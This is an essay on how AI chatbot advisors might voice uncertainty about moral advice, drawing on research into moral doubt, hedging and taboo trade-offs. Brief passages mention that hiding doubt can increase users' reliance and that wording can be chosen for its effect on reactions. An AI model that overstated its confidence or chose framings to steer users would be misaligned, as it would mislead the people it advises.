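# How AI Advisors Should Voice Uncertainty About Morally Loaded Recommendations

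## What is a morally loaded recommendation, and what can an advisor be unsure about?

An AI advisor is an AI system, usually a chatbot, that someone asks what to do. A morally loaded recommendation is advice on a choice in which someone's rights, duties or welfare are at stake, so that following it can be right or wrong. Much of the other advice people want, such as which laptop to buy or how to word a covering letter, is just useful or useless. The right answer to a morally loaded question is often in doubt, and how an advisor should speak in such cases is a problem for psychologists and philosophers of language as much as for the companies that build the systems.

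In an invented case, Maria looks after her father, who has dementia, in her own home. When he was diagnosed, she promised him he would never have to go into a care home. Two years later, he wanders at night, her young children sleep badly and get little of her time, and she can't keep caring for him without giving up her job. She explains this to a chatbot and asks whether she should move him into a care home.

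There are two ways to describe her choice. If she keeps her father at home, she loses her salary, so one could say she is weighing money against her father. Even considering that trade sounds ugly, because many people treat the care of a parent as a sacred value, one too important to trade against ordinary goods such as money. She could just as truthfully say she is weighing her father's wish against her children's needs. An advisor has to decide which of these descriptions of the same situation to answer.

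Questions like Maria's are common. In a poll of 2,000 British adults released in October 2026 by the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, 21% said they use AI chatbots for personal guidance, as did 42% of Generation Z adults (Christian Daily International, *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*). It is harder to say how many of these requests are moral ones. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined roughly 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and found that in about 38,000, or 6%, people sought a view on what they should do in their own lives. It sorted these conversations into nine domains by their most prominent topic, and ethics and four other domains together made up about a quarter of them. Maria's question would probably have been counted under health or relationships, so the ethics label must miss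 a good deal of moral advice.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about what is right

Some of the chatbot's uncertainty is factual. It can't be sure whether Maria's father would decline faster in a care home, or whether after six months he would know that he had left home. Factual uncertainty is doubt about what is the case or what will happen, and evidence could in principle remove it. But even if Maria knew exactly how each option would go for everyone in the house, she could still wonder how much her promise binds her. Her father understood the promise when she made it, but neither of them knew then what caring for him would involve. Moral uncertainty is doubt about what is right that would remain even if all the facts were known.

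Philosophers have long distinguished factual from moral uncertainty, which Theisen (2024) calls "empirical" and "normative" uncertainty. His psychology dissertation, *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, tested whether other people make the same distinction. He and a co-author, Markus Germar, asked 265 people each to describe a moral question they were unsure about and then rate statements about their doubt. The ratings fell into three clusters: a lack of information, unclear consequences, and doubt about the values themselves. In a second study, 402 people each read eight scenarios in which the researchers varied how certain the information was and how sharply values clashed. Less certain information mainly raised factual doubt, and a sharper clash mainly raised moral doubt.

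Each change also raised the other kind of doubt, though to a lesser degree. Theisen attributes this to the scales, which measured how unsure people were overall as well as what they were unsure about. Once he controlled for overall certainty, the two kinds of doubt were more clearly distinct. An advisor that tells Maria only that it is "unsure" therefore leaves her to work out whether it means the prognosis or the promise, and she may well confuse the two.

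Missing information deserves more attention with a chatbot than with a friend who knows the family, because the chatbot has only Maria's account. Her father might remember the promise differently, or might release her from it if someone asked him on a good day. Anthropic warns against overreaching from one side's account, giving the example of a model that agrees a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. In both cases the model is missing facts, though its conclusion can easily pass for a moral verdict.

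Philosophers who write about acting under moral uncertainty mostly treat it as doubt about a moral truth, which can be given a probability. Theisen's participants mostly did not see it that way. In the second of two studies on this point, more than two thirds of the answers treated the doubt as about one's own values or those of one's culture, and the most common aim in trying to resolve it was to learn about oneself and one's own views. If Maria is like them, she is partly trying to find out what she thinks, so "There is a 70% chance that you should move him" would answer a slightly different question.

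Still, a bare verdict leaves out information that the probabilities provide. These philosophers' default proposal is to maximise expected moral value. This means scoring how wrong each option would be on each moral view, multiplying each score by one's confidence in that view, and adding up the results for each option. Theisen applies this to a doctor unsure whether to perform an abortion, and the same arithmetic fits Maria's case. Say she is 70% confident that the illness has released her from her promise and 30% confident that the promise still binds her. Moving him if the promise binds her scores −100. Keeping him at home if it doesn't, to her children's detriment, scores −40. The other two combinations score zero.

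Moving him then scores 0.3 × −100 = −30, and keeping him at home scores 0.7 × −40 = −28. Keeping him at home is narrowly better, even though Maria thinks it more likely than not that she is free to move him. If the −40 were −50, moving him would be better. The numbers are arbitrary, and one of the main problems for this approach is whether rival moral views can be put on a common scale at all. But even if one rejects the arithmetic, an advisor that reports only the view it finds more likely, and omits the one it gives 30%, may leave out the consideration that should decide the matter.

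Critics reply that a person's moral beliefs make no difference to what they ought to do. They argue that if beliefs did matter, someone fully certain of a false moral view would be right, given that view, to act on it, and we couldn't blame them, but we do. Theisen and James Andow tested whether ordinary people also blame such a person. They had 251 people pick five actions they morally rejected from a list of 39 and rate how much blame someone deserved for doing each. Participants then learned how the wrongdoer had come to think the act acceptable, and rated the blame again. Even when the wrongdoer had taken opposing arguments seriously and had met only misleading evidence, blame fell no further than in a control trial designed to measure the effect of asking twice.

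So the forms of moral ignorance the study tested did not excuse wrongdoers. Participants did tend to put less blame on wrongdoers they considered blameless for holding the view, so other forms of ignorance may still be an excuse. Theisen also cautions that ignorance here means being certain of something false, and that people may judge a doubter differently. The findings therefore apply more closely to an AI advisor that is confidently wrong than to one that expresses doubt. If people treat advisors as they treated these wrongdoers, a chatbot's reasons will do little to excuse it for flatly telling Maria the wrong thing.

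### What a hedge does

A hedge is wording that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "probably" or "I lean towards". Van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony* starts from the idea that a plain statement, such as "he will settle in", signals that the speaker knows it is true. A hedge replaces that signal with a weaker one, which on his account affects both speaker and listener.

A hedge limits what the hearer may believe from the words alone: her attitude can be at most as strong as the one the speaker signalled. "It's possible that he'll settle in" doesn't entitle Maria to believe that he will. "He'll settle in, I believe" does, so a hedge doesn't always rule out belief. Speakers must actually be in the position they signal, so a hedge also leaves them with less to defend. After a plain statement, Maria can ask "How do you know?", but after "probably" the fair challenge is "Why is that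 probable?" The limit on what she may believe also applies when she passes the advice on. If she tells her brother outright that their father will settle in, she can't refer him to the advisor to defend that claim, because the advisor only called it possible.

Van Elswyk argues that the purpose of hedges is to warn the hearer how risky it is to believe what she has just heard. If hedges only protected the speaker, hearers would gain nothing from them and would have reason to suspect deception. Without hedges, a speaker who didn't know something would have to keep quiet or pretend to know it.

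People also hedge strategically, to avoid blame or to be polite. On van Elswyk's account, a speaker who knows something but says "I think" breaks no rule, because whoever knows a thing also thinks it, and this kind of hedging is very hard to detect. But the hearer learns less than she could have. As van Elswyk writes, "The speaker's strategic gain is the hearer's epistemic loss." An advisor that puts "it may be worth considering" in front of everything does this to Maria even when it has good grounds for a firm answer.

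Whether a phrase is a hedge depends on the question. If Maria asks "Should I move him?", then "I think you should" is a hedged answer. If she asks "What do you think I should do?", the same words state the advisor's opinion without hedging. People ask chatbots both questions, probably without noticing the difference.

Van Elswyk's examples concern whether a corgi has flopped down on its belly, a question quite unlike the one about Maria's promise. The account requires a speaker who can know the claim or find it probable, and many of Theisen's participants would not describe moral doubt in those terms. The half about responsibility is also hard to apply to machines. Human speakers follow the rule because they have absorbed it, fear blame and care about their reputations, but when a chatbot misleads someone, the blame falls mostly on the company behind it. The half about what the hearer may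 believe looks easier to apply. It mainly requires that the system's hedges reliably track the strength of its grounds, which researchers can test.

### Hedged verdicts, neutral surveys and refusals

A chatbot that is unsure what Maria should do could give her a hedged verdict: "I lean towards moving him, mainly because of your children, but I'm not sure how far your promise should bind you." It could neutrally survey different views: "Some people think a promise to a parent outweighs almost anything, and others think an illness like this changes what the promise requires of you." Or it could refuse: "I can't advise you on this decision."

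These three answers leave Maria in different positions, although none is a firm yes or no and a tired reader may take them for the same evasion. The hedged verdict gives her a direction and a reason she can argue with. The survey makes only plain claims about what people think, so the advisor is responsible only for describing those views fairly. The refusal commits the advisor to nothing. Van Elswyk's argument gives a reason to prefer hedging to silence, but he doesn't compare hedging with a survey, which is the harder comparison.

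The answer depends partly on what the person wanted. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests to language models, the systems behind chatbots, by whether the person wants a judgment or decision or wants help reaching one. Someone who asks only for "a good place to start" belongs in the second group, and an overview may suit them well, but someone who asks "Should I?" has asked for a verdict. Yet people don't always stand by such requests. A group of 52 volunteers who donated their chat histories had underestimated how often they asked for verdicts, and many were surprised and unhappy to learn it.

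Cheng and colleagues also worry that if very many people defer to the same few systems on personal questions, the providers will gain outsized influence over what people value. That is a serious reason for a chatbot to survey views even when it leans toward one. But Maria asked which way the chatbot leans and why, and a survey alone tells her neither. If the chatbot has no lean, it can say so and survey the views without hiding anything from her.

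### Calibration, and the price of honest doubt

How strongly an advisor should hedge is a question of calibration, which means being as confident as one has reason to be. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain. If it rains on only 50% of them, she was too confident. A single day shows very little about her calibration. Calibrated forecasts can also be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. We could run the same kind of check on predictions about how patients like Maria's father fare after a move. But no measurable outcome can settle the question about the promise, so calibration has to mean something else for questions of that kind.

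A chatbot may seem less authoritative when it hedges, even if its doubt is real and its hedge is accurate. Van Elswyk considers the same objection to hedging by people, and answers it with experiments by Tenney and colleagues, whose participants found an inaccurate speaker more believable if the speaker had hesitated than if they had sounded confident. That is reassuring where mistakes come to light. But nobody will later show Maria that her promise bound her after all, so an overconfident moral advisor is unlikely to be found out in the way an overconfident witness can be.

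Hesitation over a moral question may also suggest something about the speaker's character. Maria could hear "I'm not sure how much your promise binds you" as candour, as evasion, or as coldness towards a sick man. Honest doubt can therefore still make people trust the speaker less. There is also a commercial incentive to leave doubt out, since Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models' reluctance to express uncertainty made people rely on them more.

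## Why can merely weighing a trade-off provoke outrage?

Suppose the chatbot tells Maria that it has weighed her salary against her father's wish and finds the choice hard. She might resent that more than any verdict, because it treats her father as something with a price. Psychologists have studied this kind of reaction since the 1990s, chiefly Philip Tetlock and his collaborators, who distinguish three kinds of trade-off. A routine trade-off sets one ordinary good against another, as when someone pays more rent for a shorter commute. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary good, such as a child's life against a hospital's budget. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one child's life against another's. Their most relevant finding for an unsure advisor is that hesitation made a decision maker look worse in a taboo trade-off and better in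 a tragic one.

### How the model works

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) sets out the sacred-value-protection model, which proposes that people also behave like amateur theologians, who defend certain values against contamination and for whom a flat refusal to think about something can be admirable. The paper argues against two familiar pictures of human thought, in which people are amateur scientists who want accurate beliefs or amateur economists who want the best deal. On either picture, refusing even to consider an option is a failing.

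Tetlock and colleagues define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendent significance, which rules out even comparing it with ordinary goods. Such values needn't be religious, and for many people they include racial equality and individual autonomy. The definition concerns what a community professes, and Tetlock and colleagues grant that people may give the value far less than infinite weight when they actually choose.

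Communities also differ in what they hold sacred. Tetlock and Oppenheimer (2008), in *The boundaries of the thinkable*, cite unborn life among opponents of abortion, property rights among libertarians, and the objective testing of claims among scientists. Anyone who asks such a community what is so special about its value seems dim or ill-intentioned. A chatbot with millions of users is bound to have some who find a given comparison ordinary and others who find it insulting, and it often won't know which it is talking to.

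The next step in the model explains why comparing two values can do harm. Tetlock and colleagues draw on a concept from moral philosophy, constitutive incommensurability, which means that comparing two values undermines one of them. Someone who works out how large a pay rise would make up for losing a friend has already shown that they aren't much of a friend, whatever figure they reach and even if they turn the money down. By contrast, comparing apples with oranges is merely difficult, and shoppers do it every week without shame.

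If weighing a taboo trade-off is itself an offence, weighing it for longer should be a worse one. The model therefore predicts that the longer people believe someone considered the trade-off, the more harshly they will judge that person, even one who ends up protecting the sacred value. It predicts the reverse for tragic trade-offs, since taking a long time to decide which of two children to save shows respect for both lives.

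The harsh judgment is moral outrage, which on this account combines anger or contempt, a low opinion of the offender's character, and a wish to punish. It can extend to people who merely tolerate the offender. An advisor that surveys different views neutrally could therefore provoke it too, because a user could take an even-handed mention of the case for putting money first as a sign that the advisor tolerates doing so.

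The second predicted response is moral cleansing. People who consider a forbidden comparison, even briefly before rejecting it, are expected to feel tainted and look for ways to reaffirm the value it threatens, such as volunteering for a related cause. Maria would direct any outrage at the chatbot, but she would also feel tainted herself, because its question about what her job is worth to her would make her think about it.

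### Market reasoning in the wrong relationship

So far the model leaves open which comparisons a community will forbid. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, answer this with a theory of relationships that Alan Fiske, an anthropologist, had developed earlier. It holds that people organise their dealings with one another by four basic models:

- In communal sharing, members of a group give and take without keeping count, as families usually do with care.
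- In authority ranking, people defer to those above them.
- In equality matching, they keep things even by taking turns, returning favours or giving each person one vote.
- In market pricing, they work with prices, rates and ratios.

Each culture has its own rules about which model of relationships applies where. A trade-off becomes taboo when someone applies the reasoning of one model to a matter that belongs to another. Examples range from the minor, such as paying a dinner host for the meal instead of inviting them back, to the serious, such as buying votes. People react worst when someone applies market pricing to a communal relationship, whereas treating a business relationship as a communal one may even seem kind.

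This explains why mentioning Maria's salary can be offensive in one sentence and unobjectionable in the next, even though the amount is the same. Comparing the salary with her father's comfort brings market pricing into a family. When the salary is described as what pays for her children's food and home, it belongs to the same communal obligations as his care.

Fiske and Tetlock also argue that no fifth, higher model exists to settle conflicts between the four. Hospitals and governments still have to make choices that cross these boundaries because resources run out. Officials tend to disguise the trade-off, delay it or pass it to someone else. Fiske and Tetlock write that for officials who want to avoid trouble, reasoning carefully and openly about the trade-off is "likely to be the least effective strategy".

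That prediction is awkward for anyone who wants advisors to be open about their doubts. But it concerns officials who answer to a large public, and the article supports its account of outrage with theory and pilot data. Someone who asks for private advice has at least invited the reasoning, and she may have to make the choice whether or not anyone spells out the trade-off.

### The hospital director

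In the first of the experiments they reported in 2000, Tetlock and colleagues tested whether taboo trade-offs provoke more outrage than routine ones. Between 1991 and 1994 they recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political groups and classed 90 of them as libertarians, conservatives, liberals or Marxist socialists. The students judged five routine transactions, such as buying food or a house, and nine taboo ones, such as buying votes, body organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On seven-point scales, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo transactions and 2.68 for the routine ones. The libertarians showed little outrage at either, though there were only 12 of them. The socialists objected more than the other groups even to routine purchases, and liberals objected more than conservatives to paying doctors and lawyers, so which transactions students treated as routine or taboo varied with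 their politics.

The same experiment tested for moral cleansing. Students rated how willing they were to help fight a (fictitious) ballot measure that would legalise trade in adoption rights, and half of them did so after judging the taboo transactions. Judging the transactions beforehand raised willingness by about a point among liberals and conservatives, to roughly 5.6 out of 7, but made little difference among libertarians and socialists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the liberals and conservatives may have felt soiled and wanted to feel clean, or that the list of transactions may have alerted them to a political threat they then wanted to stop.

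Experiment 2 tested the prediction about deliberation. Each of 228 participants read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who manages health care at a large hospital. In the taboo versions, Robert can save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant, but the transplant will cost the hospital $1,000,000 that it could spend on better equipment or on salaries to attract talented doctors. In the tragic versions, only one liver is available, and Robert must choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old boy.

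Participants then read that Robert either saw the decision as easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it only after much time and thought. Finally, they learned whether he had saved Johnny. The two kinds of trade-off, two ways of deciding and two outcomes combine to make the eight versions of the story.

The outrage score, from 1 to 7, mainly combined participants' ratings of how bad, foolish, immoral and unfair the decision was and how much it disgusted them. A separate score covered punishment, such as whether Robert should lose his job and whether participants would end a friendship with him. The average outrage scores are below.

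| What Robert did | Decided quickly and easily | Decided slowly and with difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo: kept the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic: saved Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Tragic: saved the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

With the two outcomes combined, slow and difficult deliberation raised outrage over the taboo trade-off from 3.23 to 4.48 and lowered outrage over the tragic trade-off from 4.37 to 3.18, both as predicted.

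The individual conditions show that agonising over the taboo trade-off increased outrage mainly when Robert made the choice almost everyone would want. He scored 1.51 for outrage when he saved Johnny quickly, the lowest figure in the experiment, and 3.43 when he agonised first. When he kept the money, agonising raised his outrage score by only about half a point, which was not statistically significant. His punishment score for keeping the money was 3.35 when he decided quickly and 4.13 when he agonised, the highest of the eight conditions.

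Even so, "outrage" is a strong word for a score of 3.43, which is below the middle of the scale and close to the scores of the Roberts who agonised over two boys. Readers did not give the slow rescuer the near-perfect marks they gave the quick one, but they did not treat him as a villain. An advisor that hesitates over a taboo trade-off and then recommends the right choice might likewise lose some goodwill without making anyone furious.

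Readers of the slow taboo versions were also the most eager to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign, averaging 5.33, compared with 4.46 for readers of the quick ones. They were about equally eager whether or not Robert had saved Johnny. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that readers found it hard to condemn a man who had done the right thing but felt uneasy that the decision had been so close, though they acknowledge that they thought of this explanation afterwards.

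### Other ways to read the result

Robert's speed and his difficulty always changed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them people minded. This is a serious gap for chatbots, because they reply within seconds to hard and easy questions alike, and a user would learn that a chatbot found a question difficult mostly from what it writes. A chatbot that calls a question hard may escape criticism if readers objected to the time Robert took, but it will be judged as he was if they objected to his finding the decision hard at all. The experiment also had no version that left out how Robert decided, so we can't tell whether people judged the slow rescuer more harshly than they otherwise would have, or the quick one more favorably.

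Another possible explanation, simpler because it needs no sacred values, is that people think badly of anyone who dithers over an easy question or rushes a hard one. Most readers probably thought the right answer was obvious in the taboo story, while in the tragic story neither boy had a better claim. The outrage score included a rating for "foolish", which would fit a director who took weeks to decide whether to repair a leaking roof. The experiment had no version with an ordinary choice and an obvious answer, which would have separated the two explanations. The cleansing results somewhat favour the sacred-value account, since it is hard to see why dithering alone would make readers want to volunteer.

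If the simpler explanation is right, an advisor should worry about whether the user thinks the answer is obvious. Maria evidently doesn't, since she asked. That is some reason to expect her to be more patient with doubt than Robert's judges were, although she might still find one part of the question obvious, such as whether her salary should count.

Robert also decides whether a child lives, whereas an advisor only recommends. The participants had not asked him for anything and had nothing at stake. Maria both receives the advice and must make the decision, and none of the eight versions put a reader in her position.

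A later experiment in the same paper comes a little closer, because its participants made the decision themselves. Tetlock and colleagues asked 330 people to play insurance agents and set the price of a fire policy for a homeowner in a high-risk neighbourhood. Some then learned that most people in such neighbourhoods were Black. People with liberal views on race cut their price by $190 on average, and everyone else by $22. Liberals who had based their original price on the risk figures also became keener to attend events such as a rally for racial equality. The model ties cleansing to the particular value under threat, so it doesn't readily explain why they also became keener to help find a missing student. The fire statistic was accurate within the exercise, which suggests that an advisor may offend with a correct estimate as well as with a price, and leave a person who has relied on it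 feeling compromised.

The paper doesn't describe the 228 people who judged Robert, but the setting and date make it very likely that they were Americans in the 1990s. People used to other ways of paying for health care might draw the line between routine and taboo trade-offs elsewhere, as Fiske and Tetlock's theory predicts. There is also no known direct replication of the experiment. The interaction between deliberation and type of trade-off was reassuringly large, but it rests on one story about one hospital. The size of the effect on how people judged the slow rescuer calls for particular caution, because it comes from comparing only two of the eight groups.

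### Why a taboo choice can feel easy

If people decide taboo trade-offs easily, Robert's difficulty will look strange to them, and perhaps like a sign of poor character. *What's bad is easy* (Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin, 2007) sought to separate choices that people refuse because they are taboo from those they refuse because they are complicated or confusing.

The study used 22 short scenarios, including one in which a car maker decides against a recall because repairs would cost too much for the lives saved, and another about a plan to log old trees in a national park in search of a drug for multiple sclerosis. Four scenarios were harmless counterparts of others. For example, an insurer charges different rates to black and white customers in one scenario, and to smokers and non-smokers in its harmless counterpart. The analysis covered 248 people, recruited through a student newspaper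 in Oregon, who each read 11 scenarios. They rated how acceptable each one was, said what payment would make them approve of it, and marked how far various reasons explained their objections. Some reasons were emotional, such as disgust, and others were intellectual, such as the number of things to consider.

People largely agreed about which proposals were bad. On a five-point scale, average acceptability ranged from 1.52 for the car maker to 4.32 for growing artificial skin to treat burns. Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that feeling mainly drove taboo responses, and that even the sums of money people named were better understood as expressions of attitude than as valuations. Someone who says no amount would be enough is mostly expressing a feeling about the plan.

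When feeling has already settled a choice, there is nothing left to work out, which is presumably the ease the title refers to. In *The Cost of Conviction*, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman makes the related argument that people often frame issues in terms of sacred values because this is simple and easy to communicate, even when thinking about consequences would make a large problem more tractable. In the studies he reports, people were less willing to compromise and more prone to outrage when issues were framed by sacred values than when they were framed by consequences.

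Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that the two kinds of refusal call for different responses. Others should respect a refusal that expresses a deep conviction, but someone who refuses out of confusion may want help. An advisor faces the same problem when Maria says "I can't even think about the money". She could mean that money has no place in the decision, or that she can't face a spreadsheet of care-home fees after another night without sleep. Going through the figures would be intrusive if she meant the first but kind if she meant the second, and the easiest way to find out is to ask her.

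### Changing the description

The line between taboo and acceptable trade-offs has moved over history. Feudal lords came to sell land that their class had once held sacred, and Americans stopped accepting that a man could pay someone else to do his military service. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that the line can also move within a conversation. People respond to taboo trade-offs with outrage, but they often go along with the same violation once someone redescribes it as a routine or a tragic choice.

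Robert's dilemma shows that it may take little rewording to change how a trade-off is seen. The $1,000,000 would pay for equipment and good doctors, which would almost certainly save a life at some point. An official who wanted to defend keeping the money could truthfully describe the choice as Johnny's life against the lives of future patients, which would turn a taboo trade-off into a tragic one. He could make it routine by calling it a decision about the capital budget and not mentioning Johnny.

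Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, in *Attending to Moral Values*, describe one of Tetlock's experiments on people who firmly opposed a market in body organs. The experimenter told them that sales would be allowed only where they saved lives that would otherwise be lost, that the poor would get financial help to buy organs, and that rules would stop poor people from selling their own out of desperation. After hearing this, 40% changed their minds.

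Wording doesn't explain all of this, because the extra information described a different and arguably much better policy. It gave people who opposed organ markets because they exploit the poor a good reason to reconsider, and changing their minds for that reason is no evidence that their principle was weak. The other 60% stayed opposed. The experiment shows that many people who call a trade unthinkable will consider it when its terms change, but it provides much less evidence about whether a new label alone would have the same effect.

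More recently, Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) tested redescription in both directions in *Reframing of moral dilemmas reveals an unexpected “positivity bias”*, giving people dilemmas that first appeared tragic and then taboo, or the other way round. In one study, 315 adults recruited online each judged 24 scenarios before and after receiving the new information. Judgments moved more readily in the favourable direction, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had given them reason to expect bad news to count for more. If this holds for advisors, a chatbot that has clumsily put a price on someone's father may be able to recover by saying what the money would protect.

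Conflicts between sacred values can also weaken taboos outside the laboratory. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan, 2013) argues that taboos against certain weapons may stop constraining individual leaders when those taboos conflict with other norms the leaders hold, and examines the American general George Marshall as a case. A person who sees two duties in conflict can consider breaking one without feeling that they have traded it for something less important.

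Describing Maria's choice as a tragic trade-off is at least as accurate as describing it as a taboo one, since her children's needs really are at stake. But a son who wants his inheritance intact could misleadingly describe choosing a cheaper care home as a choice between his mother and his children's future. A milder reaction therefore doesn't show that a description is right, and whether an AI may choose its description with people's reactions in mind is a question of honesty as well as psychology.

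### Are sacred values really sacred?

If a few added facts can change so many minds, perhaps the values were never sacred. Several researchers have concluded roughly this, and describe such values as "pseudo-sacred" or as posturing. Iliev and colleagues disagree, but they present the argument fairly.

Part of the case against infinite values is logical. A parent who placed infinite value on a child's safety would have to spend every hour and every pound on it, and would break into a closed pharmacy for a thermometer if the child felt warm. No sane parent does this. Someone with two infinite values would be unable to choose when they conflicted, yet people do decide tragic trade-offs, however unhappily. These arguments count against reading "infinite" literally. They are weaker against Tetlock and colleagues' definition, which is about what communities profess.

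Researchers often identify a sacred value, which the psychologist Jonathan Baron calls a "protected value", by asking whether someone would accept an action if its benefits were great enough. Those who say no benefit would be enough count as holding the value. But when Baron and a colleague asked people to think of counterexamples to their own absolute rules, fewer of them continued to endorse the rules. People who held a protected value against some harm also behaved much like everyone else when the chance of causing the harm was small enough. Other studies have found that people will trade such values away if the exchange is indirect.

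Iliev and colleagues reply that a value can be sincere and still depend on what a person is attending to. In one of their experiments, participants named the colours of words on a list. Those who considered abortion an important issue, whichever side they were on, were slower when the words related to abortion, such as "fetus", than when they were neutral. People who thought the issue unimportant showed no such delay.

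A further experiment used an anchor, an irrelevant number that tends to pull people's estimates towards it. Participants read that abortion figures in Europe had almost doubled over an arbitrary number of years, then guessed a percentage for the United States. The number of years influenced most people's guesses but had virtually no effect on those who said abortion was unacceptable whatever the benefits, apparently because the topic itself took up their attention.

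Posturing is a poor explanation for either result, because people wouldn't name a colour a fraction of a second late to display their convictions. The results don't refute the critics' main point, since a person can care intensely about something and still give some of it up for a good enough reason. But they cast doubt on the inference that someone willing to trade a value never sincerely held it. In Iliev and colleagues' view, people with strong moral values care about both an action itself and its consequences, and the situation helps determine which of the two they notice.

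So an advisor should be slow to treat inconsistency as insincerity. Maria may refuse to discuss her salary while she is talking about the promise, then ask ten minutes later what the care home charges, and she could be sincere both times.

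## What do people infer about someone who voices moral doubt?

When Robert, the hospital director, agonised before saving the child, readers judged him more harshly than when he decided at once. On the sacred-value account, they objected to his weighing the child's life against money at all. But they may also have inferred from his hesitation that he was tempted to protect the budget. If so, the harm done by voicing doubt depends on what listeners think it reveals about the speaker. In experiments with human speakers, listeners have taken doubt as a sign of mixed motives, unreliability, tolerance, a lack of moral seriousness or a hidden opinion, and some of these inferences help the speaker.

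### Mixed motives

*How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, 2012) compares a moral decision to a tug-of-war between good and bad motives. The contest ends quickly if one side is much stronger and lasts longer if the two are nearly equal. An observer who knows only how long someone took to decide can therefore infer how certain they were, then the balance of their motives, and then their character. A quick decision should make a good act look better and a bad act look worse.

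In the first of two experiments, 119 students and local residents in Berkeley read about two men who each found a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin decided quickly what to do, while Nate decided only after deliberating long and carefully. Some participants read that both men handed the wallet in, and others read that both kept the money. On a seven-point scale, participants rated Justin's certainty at 6.17 and Nate's at 2.33. They judged Justin to be the better man when both returned the wallet and the worse man when both kept the money. Once the researchers accounted for how certain each man had seemed, the difference in character ratings disappeared. Participants rated Nate as the more impulsive of the two, even though he took longer to decide.

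In the second experiment, 553 undergraduates read a more disturbing story. Pamela is struggling to support two children when her rich employer, whose interest in her son makes her uneasy, offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy. She accepts or refuses, after either three seconds or three days. Each participant read one version, which stated how long she took but not how hard she found the choice. They inferred her certainty from the time alone, rating it 5.55 when she decided quickly and 3.43 when she decided slowly. They condemned her more when she accepted in three seconds than when she took three days. They thought slightly better of her when she refused in three seconds, but this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = .09).

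Participants also rated how much Pamela wanted the money and how much she wanted to protect her children. When she refused quickly, they rated the protective motive 3.89 points higher than the greedy one. When she refused slowly, the difference was 2.78 points. Participants still saw the slow Pamela as a protective mother, but one who had felt some temptation.

An advisor that gives good advice hesitantly resembles the Pamela who refuses slowly, the case with the weakest evidence. Participants penalized hesitation over a good act heavily when they saw a quick man and a slow man side by side, but only slightly when they saw one woman alone. Most people who ask for advice have no quicker advisor to compare with the hesitant one.

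Pamela's choice is also a very stark taboo trade-off, so it further tests Tetlock and colleagues' model, which predicts that considering the sale for three days should look worse than considering it for three seconds, whatever she decides. Robert's readers leaned slightly that way when he kept the money, but Pamela's readers judged her less harshly when she sold after three days than after three seconds. The two experiments measured different things, since Robert's readers mostly rated his decision and Pamela's rated her character. Taking days may make a decision look worse but make the person look a little less corrupt. Still, Critcher and colleagues had about 140 people for each version of Pamela's story, against fewer than 30 for each version of Robert's, and their result is a good reason to doubt that weighing a taboo trade-off always looks worse than deciding quickly.

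The tug-of-war also needs a bad motive on one side, and Critcher and colleagues limit their prediction to choices between a moral and an immoral course. If a friend of Maria's hesitates between her father's wish and her children's needs, both motives reflect well on the friend. That would explain why Robert did better by agonising over two sick boys. It also suggests that if Maria's brother says he is "torn" about the care home and she suspects he is thinking of his inheritance, his doubt will count against him.

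### An unreliable partner

Doubt might also suggest that a speaker won't stick to a rule when doing so requires sacrifice. The relevant experiments distinguish consequentialist judgments, which depend only on which option has the best results, from deontological ones, which depend on duties and rights that can forbid an act even when its results would be better.

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless Adam pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger. Participants read what another person thought Adam should do, with a one-line reason. Because that person was recommending an action rather than taking one, they are a closer match for an advisor than Robert or Pamela.

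Participants then played a trust game with the speaker. They could send the speaker some of their money, which the experimenter would multiply, and the speaker could return as much as they liked. In a version with real payments and 144 participants, people sent 59% of their money to speakers who had said Adam shouldn't push and 40% to speakers who had said he should. Agreement with the speaker doesn't fully explain the difference, because participants who favoured pushing generally showed no preference for speakers who shared their view.

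Everett and colleagues think people prefer someone who refuses to use a stranger's body to stop a trolley, even to save five lives, because that person makes a safer partner. Such a person probably won't betray a friend when betrayal would do more good than harm. If that is what listeners look for, doubt about a rule ought to worry them, because someone who isn't sure that promises bind might not keep a promise to them.

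In one of the studies, 292 participants learned what a speaker had recommended and whether the speaker had found the judgment "very easy" or "very difficult" to make. Participants rated speakers who would push the man as more moral if they had found the judgment difficult, a medium-sized effect (0.55 standard deviations). They also rated these speakers as somewhat more trustworthy, but not significantly so. They rated speakers who refused to push as slightly less moral and less trustworthy if the judgment had been difficult, but neither difference was significant. The difference between how much money participants sent to speakers who would push and to those who refused was about the same whether the judgment had been easy or difficult.

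Unlike Robert, these speakers only said how hard they had found the question, and nobody learned how long they took. Their words alone evidently changed people's opinions of their morals, more than they changed how much people would stake on them. But with about 73 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect on trust. Everett and colleagues offer an explanation similar to Critcher and colleagues', that finding the question hard shows that a speaker who recommends breaking a rule still takes the rule seriously.

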